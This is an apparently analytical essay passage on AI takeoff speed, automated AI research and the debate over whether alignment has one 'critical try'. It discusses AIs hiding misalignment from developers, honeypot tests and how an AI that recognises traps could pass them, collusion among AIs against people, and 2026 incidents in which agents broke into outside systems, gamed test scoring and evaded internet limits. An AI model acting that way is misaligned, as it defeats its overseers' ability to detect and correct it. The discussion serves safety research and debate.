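Waiting for experiments could slow every cycle. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. AI might reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments or running them on smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Economists have tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up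 for a shortage of computing power, but the results are unclear.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a more general argument that experiments limit what intelligence can achieve. In Luuk's simulation, an agent looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction p of the hypotheses would help, its chance of picking a useful one is

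β + (1 − β)p

When useful hypotheses are very rare, p is close to zero and the chance is close to β. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis is then ten times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, and its advantage can never be larger. The time each test takes matters even more. The perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

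The simulation assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, so a smarter agent can't design a quicker test or learn enough from one test to skip later ones. The tenfold limit also comes from setting the ordinary agent's β at 0.1, and would be a hundredfold if β were 0.01. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research falls between physical experiments and purely digital work, since no one has to grow cells or build prototypes, but a large training run can still take months.

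Even much better software may need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that past advances in AI methods have helped large models more than small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 10,000 adds nothing.

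A speed-up may also be temporary if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one stage to a hundredth, the whole process still needs just over half as much as before, and progress then stalls until something improves the other stage. The speed-up could put one lab ahead for a while, but its rivals could catch up during the stall.

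A shortage of chips holds back followers as well as the leader. In Gan's model of racing labs, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed. A lab that puts a quarter of its computing power into research instead of half takes 22 months to get through takeoff instead of 18. Although the delay is only four months, the same equations imply that the slower lab would be 44% of the way through when the faster one finished.

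On the other hand, growing computing power helps latecomers repeat what a leader has already done. In the scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab's computing power quadruples every year. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow the leader's path exactly, using an eighth of its computing power where the leader used half. It stays a year behind but needs no stolen ideas. However, it must keep buying chips at the same rate, and a leader with much larger profits might prevent this by outbidding it.

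### How much AI research AI did in 2026

The easiest figures to collect measure the volume of code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by 2026 Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding tool in early 2025, and that code output per person was eight times as high. But a researcher who merges eight times as many lines hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries.

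AI has also improved at the decisions that guide research. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or a model train better, but it still fails most of the time on complex debugging. Many tasks in AI research take a person only a few hours, as Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) points out, so AI can do many of them before it can run a whole project.

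In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a systematic error in their judgment would affect the whole series. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone planning for slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The index could reach 50% within months, although work that Claude leads under supervision isn't the same as automated work.

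A share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% had taken no time and the remaining 74% had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have been 1.35 times as fast. This fits a system card (the report a lab publishes with a new model) from the same month, in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to a doubling, but it covers every cause of faster progress, including extra chips and staff.

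OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's real research tasks also suggests that the system automates less than its name implies.

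Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's help is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that AI could keep going without any growth in staff or chips. They calculated how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise labs' research productivity. By their estimate, making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration fades unless those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point.

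They then estimated how much productivity labs have been gaining per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear gain from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough".

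The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It comes from engineers' impressions of their own work. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of research.

The conclusion could still be wrong. If r is about 2, as the newer estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% average would exceed it. The return may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If half the fourfold gain (a doubling) had come with the last four points, each of those points would have been worth almost 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they consider repeated measurement a priority. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

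Watching the overall pace of progress wouldn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI is improving from whether each improvement strengthens the next. In its model, the feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast for other reasons without self-amplification. A lab that measured the effect of each new model on its own research would have a better chance of noticing self-amplification early than outsiders who see only benchmark scores.

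Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In September he published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others. People from rival labs and universities evidently take that possibility seriously, but that doesn't establish how strong the feedback from automated research is.

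### Would the larger lead be decisive?

A lab that turned a three-month head start into 30 months' worth of progress might not be 30 months ahead in everything. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate at first in work that a program can check, such as coding, mathematics and games. The lab might then have far better software while its AI was only slightly better at running a factory or persuading a government. They also warn that even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power during rapid progress. Hacking is the most worrying case, because it depends on code and an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

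Approval from other people could limit how quickly a lab can use its advantage. Luuk took a digital task with 100 parts and added 10 steps that required authorisation. A highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without these steps, but only 2.8 times as fast with them, because both had to wait for permission. This limit holds only if the AI can't avoid or forge the authorisation, and a lab far ahead in hacking might be able to do both.

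Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argued that AI could make a disarming first strike more effective but would struggle to make anyone sure it would work. A country can't rehearse a strike, or a cyberattack on an enemy's command network, against the actual target. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. The guests thought that even a 95% effective strike wouldn't remove the threat of retaliation, since a country with 200 warheads would have ten left. They thought the most plausible way to stop retaliation was to attack the networks that connect leaders to their weapons.

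Deterrence of this kind protects nuclear-armed states from open attack. It gives much less protection to rival companies, to countries without nuclear weapons, or to a government gradually losing control to a company on its own territory, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

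## If takeoff is gradual and shared, is there still a try that cannot be corrected?

There is still such a try if AI ever becomes able to take over. People will at some point run an AI with that ability for the first time, however smoothly AI's abilities grow and however many labs share them. If its goals are wrong, nobody will be able to undo the result. Yudkowsky calls this first run the "first critical try". It could still succeed, because people may have learned enough from weaker AIs by then. Without the local-takeoff premise, the argument that it will fail rests mostly on the claim that they won't have learned enough. That claim is plausible, but far less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares make it out to be.

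### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous if, for example, it could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put together the ingredients of a nanomachine, or if it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a lot from AIs too weak to do such things, because they survive their mistakes with them, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

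He doesn't think alignment is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. They would also eventually find out for themselves which ideas work if they had unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither the textbook nor the retries.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why good behaviour in weaker AIs might not last. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are harmless and then use it where they aren't, so the training never covers the conditions that matter most. An AI also has no real chance to overpower its developers until it is strong enough to succeed. Developers can simulate such a chance earlier, but Yudkowsky expects training in a toy setting to produce only patches, which would fail in a much smarter AI.

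Deception makes this worse. If AIs become able to fool their developers at about the time the typical alignment problem appears, then about half of all alignment problems will first appear after AIs can hide them.

None of these reasons requires a local takeoff or a sudden jump. Yudkowsky adds, as a separate reason for worry, that fast gains in capability seem likely and could break many safeguards at about the same time.

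*AGI Ruin* even assumes that rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too. The leader therefore couldn't build a weak, safe AI and stop there. It would have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", something large enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one. His example, which he didn't recommend, was destroying all the world's graphics chips. Such an act requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage, so Yudkowsky's solution needs one project to be ahead, even though the danger he describes can arise without that.

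Christiano rejected the pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up opportunities that a misaligned AI might exploit to grow. He also thought governments would correctly see a lab powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act as a threat to their existence. If he is right, a shared takeoff leaves more ways to avoid catastrophe than Yudkowsky allowed.

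### One critical try, with practice

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of often treating the two claims as one.

The accusation is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky says that weaker systems can teach people a lot. But he says this is enough only if people foresee the problems that will appear later, produce them early in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still work on the stronger systems. He thinks meeting all three conditions would be hard.

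Christiano is more hopeful about each of them. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and they can study an AI that fakes good behaviour before any AI is strong enough for the faking to be fatal. The other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve this one, and once they do, they can go on to study the rest. He also sees no reason for developers to train an AI at a low level of intelligence and then trust it at a far higher one, since they can keep training it as its intelligence rises.

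He thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would have been friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans had carefully run the programme, it might have broken down only at a level far above present human ability. This is also an untested analogy, but it drops the assumption in Yudkowsky's comparison that nobody checks what humans want or tries to correct it.

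Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that having one critical try makes alignment a much harder institutional problem but not so much harder a scientific one.

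Space flight shows how both halves of his distinction can be true. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares controlling a superintelligence to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in advance. The Mars Polar Lander was lost on arrival in 1999, at a cost of more than $100 million. Other landers have succeeded on the first attempt because engineers can calculate how a spacecraft will behave in an atmosphere it has never entered, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI's goals.

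### The book and the dragon

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The middle of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable, whose developers leave it to think for sixteen hours one night. Sable decides to acquire new skills, finds a way around its training, escapes and eventually takes over.

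Several reviewers thought the argument depended on a jump in AI capability that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't defended. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), wrote that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one try. She thought they would have only one if present AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar complaints. The computer scientist Boaz Barak found that the argument implicitly assumed a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and all other AI. Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI that "wakes up" and becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice, and after arguing with them he still didn't understand why.

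In his reply to Collier, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI compared the situation to an asteroid detected so late that people can try to deflect it only once. What they already know about spacecraft is relevant, but they can't try again after a miss, because the damage would be global and irreversible. He thinks work on present AI is likewise relevant but insufficient. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has won, and that they also allow for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment.

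Harms is right that having one attempt doesn't require a discontinuity. Collier accepted part of his reply and admitted that she had used too extreme a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's view. She still thought their argument needed a radical break to show that disaster is certain. If Sable's behaviour is only a stronger form of what developers saw in earlier models, she asked, why wouldn't the lessons from those models help to contain it? Another commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable might have had the same thoughts without being smart enough to act on them. That makes the story more continuous, but it also suggests that developers could have found those thoughts earlier.

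Yudkowsky defended the argument to Buck Shlegeris with a story about a dragon, in which everything happens gradually. As Shlegeris summarised it, people would have huge problems however slowly AI advanced, because the problems that occur when AIs can take over are crucially different from those that occur when they can't. Shlegeris replied that people could assess this only by asking what would happen if progress really were gradual, such as whether they would have seen the same strange behaviour in weaker models if they had looked harder. He complained that his opponents kept switching between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if capabilities rose gradually.

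Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Shlegeris strongly liked the book's first two parts and enjoyed it far more than he had expected. But his question is about the weak point of the dragon story. Gradual growth may still lead to a threshold, and people may still be unable to learn enough before reaching it, but the existence of a threshold doesn't imply that they will be.

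Testers could look harder by offering an AI fake chances to escape or seize control. Suppose they stage 99 fake chances for every real one, and the AI can't tell them apart. Whenever it sees a chance, the odds are 99 to 1 that it is a trap, so acting makes sense only if success is worth more than 99 times what the AI would lose by getting caught. An AI that acts anyway will almost certainly do so first in a test. But if it can recognise the traps, it will pass all 99 tests and take the real chance. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is* thought a chance to take over the world would be hard to fake. How well these tests work therefore depends on how good AIs are at recognising them. Researchers can measure this in weaker models, but it may change as models improve.

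Crossing a threshold can also have abrupt effects without any jump in ability. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* distinguishes an AI's intelligence, which may rise smoothly, from what matters, such as whether it can outwit humanity. A takeover probably takes many steps, so small gains in reliability could suddenly make one possible.

One reader nevertheless compared alignment to car safety, which engineers improve steadily without ever solving it completely. Another answered with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart because seals in one booster got too cold to hold back hot gas. But seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and engineers had warned against launching in the cold. These partial failures let engineers learn about an all-or-nothing one, yet the launch went ahead. This fits Christiano's view that institutions are a bigger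 obstacle than the science.

Collier also doubted that AI can take over at some fixed level of intelligence, because success depends on the world it faces as well as on the AI. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's stories would need many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. *The title is reasonable* replies that many people who reject the book's thesis aren't really imagining an AI that could outmanoeuvre everyone. Both points can be true, because better defences would delay the critical try, perhaps for a long time, but AI that keeps improving could still overtake them.

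### Can each generation align the next?

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. He thinks humans would first try to align or control an AI slightly below human level. With its help, they would work on one at human level, and then, with help from both, on one slightly above it. In his view, humans therefore won't have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves.

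This could produce an enormous amount of research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times normal speed. Together they would do more than 8,000 years of work every month. Even if today's alignment research looks hopeless, they might think of something nobody has tried.

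Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that such help will arrive in time, because AI might become able to take over before it becomes useful for alignment. Christiano thinks the useful AI will come first. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. The record up to 2026 supports part of this, since AI does a growing share of AI research and can't take over the world. But AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check its answers. Useful help with alignment may come later, because no program can check whether an AI will stay loyal once it is powerful.

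The helpers also have to be trustworthy, or their work has to be easy to check. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could safely check a plan powerful enough to save the world, because an AI would base it on things people don't know. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. His reply is more convincing for an AI near human level than for one far beyond it, and MacAskill's chain starts near human level. An error at the start could still go unnoticed and affect every later generation.

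Some invented numbers show when shorter steps help. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and at each one there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all ten safely is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Dividing the same climb into twenty steps leaves the chance of completing it without a failure at 60% if each step is half as risky, and raises it to 82% if each step has only a 1% risk. Smaller steps help only if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half. This would happen if each new AI were similar enough to the last one for the old checks to keep working, which Yudkowsky doubts.

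Real steps wouldn't be independent either. If one property of the training method determines whether every step succeeds, ten steps are no riskier than one, and a researcher who fixes the method early also protects the later steps.

In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill put the risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at today's rate. He gives a 10–20% probability to a much larger acceleration, which would leave far less time to check each generation. He also wants to slow the process down and give developers ways to control AIs that turn out to be misaligned.

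His disagreement with MIRI is about certainty. If present work is relevant but insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so sure that it will stay insufficient, even with help from human-level AI and any extra time that control measures provide? Yudkowsky's points about deception and Harms's asteroid example don't support that certainty. They show that people might fail without warning, which could justify a high estimate of the risk, but being nearly certain of failure would require a much better understanding of how goals carry over from weaker AIs than anyone has. Harms himself says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

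The gap may matter less for policy. Bensinger thought that agreeing on measures such as monitoring chips mattered far more than whether the risk is 20%, 50% or higher. Shlegeris accepted that weaker claims were enough for most decisions, but pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to defend a stronger one.

### What several labs change

In a shared takeoff, several labs may run AIs that could do irreparable damage. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether one failure is enough for disaster and whether the labs' AIs tend to fail together.

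Suppose five labs each run such an AI, each with a 10% chance of having a fatal flaw. The table gives the chance of a disaster.

| | Each lab's flaws are independent | All five share the same method and flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One failed AI is enough for disaster | 41% | 10% |
| The others can contain a failed AI unless all five fail | 0.001% | 10% |

Having five labs helps enormously if their AIs' flaws are independent, because the other AIs may be able to contain one AI's failure, but it doesn't help if they all share the flaw. Real labs are somewhere in between, because they train their models separately, but the copying and hiring that keep them close together also make it more likely that a hidden flaw in one lab's AI is also in the others.

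Yudkowsky expects even AIs with different goals to cooperate against people. In his example, an AI that wants paperclips has to check a design by an AI that wants staples. The designer offers to share the universe with any checker that lets the design through, and the checker accepts if it can verify that the offer is binding. He expects a group of twenty superintelligences to make such bargains and leave humanity out.

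This kind of collusion requires AIs that can reason reliably about each other's code, which Yudkowsky says human-level minds can't do. His objection is therefore much weaker early in a gradual takeoff, when developers might use a rival's AI to check their own. Simpler kinds of collusion are still possible, and AIs with the same training may be able to collude without bargaining.

Competition could also make misaligned AIs less patient. A misaligned AI that hides its goals does best by waiting until it is almost certain to win, but in a close race its developer will soon replace it. An AI that expects its successor to have different goals, or a rival's AI to take over first, has a reason to act while its chances are still poor. If it tries with a 1% chance of success, it will almost certainly fail and give people a clear warning. An AI that expects its successors to share its goals has no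 such reason to hurry.

The same race gives developers less time to respond to a warning. Each lab worries that it may lose its place if it stops to investigate. MacAskill pointed out that stopping only the leaders would let laggards catch up, so there could be more competitors when work resumed. If one lab were far ahead, a single decision could stop the most dangerous work, but when five are close together, all five have to stop, and each needs to believe that the others will.

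### The failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers without the labs' authorisation during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. METR investigated the OpenAI case and found that hundreds of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had cooperated. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

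Gradualists can cite these events as an example of what Christiano expected. AIs acted against their developers' wishes before any of them could take over, and people found out, published investigations and changed what they were doing. In 2025 Harms wrote that developers were noticing a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. A year later, some warning signs were blatant enough to do that, at least for a few weeks.

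MIRI can point out that the trouble returned after OpenAI tightened its controls. *AGI Ruin* warned that a problem might come back after a first patch, and that developers can't rely on containing an AI. More than one lab had failures of this kind, which fits the worry about shared flaws. The pauses were also short compared with the years MIRI thinks alignment may need, and OpenAI released a newer model in November.

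The agents' cooperation is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AIs will unite against people. These agents came from one company and were working on the same test, so they had no conflict to settle by bargaining. But their cooperation shows that running many AIs doesn't automatically make them independent checks on one another.

The incidents give the least information about the failure Yudkowsky fears most, an AI that patiently hides its intentions. An AI that gets caught breaking into a computer isn't doing that. Developers who remove every failure they can see might be left with safe AIs or with AIs that are better at hiding, and the number of visible incidents would fall either way. To know which they had, they would have to understand why an agent had tried to break the rules, and they can't learn that by building better barriers around the agents.

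People have shown that they can detect some failures and pause work, which makes the gradualists' case more believable than it was in 2022. But they haven't shown that the lessons from those failures will hold for an AI that could take over, and Yudkowsky's argument still depends on the claim that they won't.

### What this means for agent foundations

If each generation of AI can help align the next, agent foundations is useful but probably not essential. Researchers could learn most of what they need from experiments, and human-level AIs could work out much of the remaining theory. People would still need enough theory to ask for the right thing and judge the answer, as Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014. That would be a smaller task than finding a complete theory of agents before takeoff begins.

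If lessons from weaker AIs don't carry over, theory becomes much more valuable, because it could describe an AI that nobody has run yet, just as physics lets engineers plan a Mars landing before they attempt one. But every leading lab would have to use the theory, and there would have to be enough time to find it, which MIRI now doubts.

Theory can become more valuable even if researchers cannot produce it. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. He takes this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Christiano thinks it is little evidence either way, because so few people have worked on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. If Christiano is right, agent foundations may be more promising than its founders now believe,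 but his argument is not a reason to prefer it to other research.

Agent foundations could also make the experiments better. Yudkowsky's first condition for learning from weaker AIs is that people foresee which problems will appear later, which they can't do by observation alone. Theorists worked out on paper that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, long before anyone had models to test for it. More predictions of that kind would give testers something definite to look for while failures are still survivable. Those predictions would have to apply to neural networks, whose goals nobody wrote down. Dewey doubts that MIRI's kind of theory can do that, and his doubt applies just as much in a gradual takeoff as in a local one.
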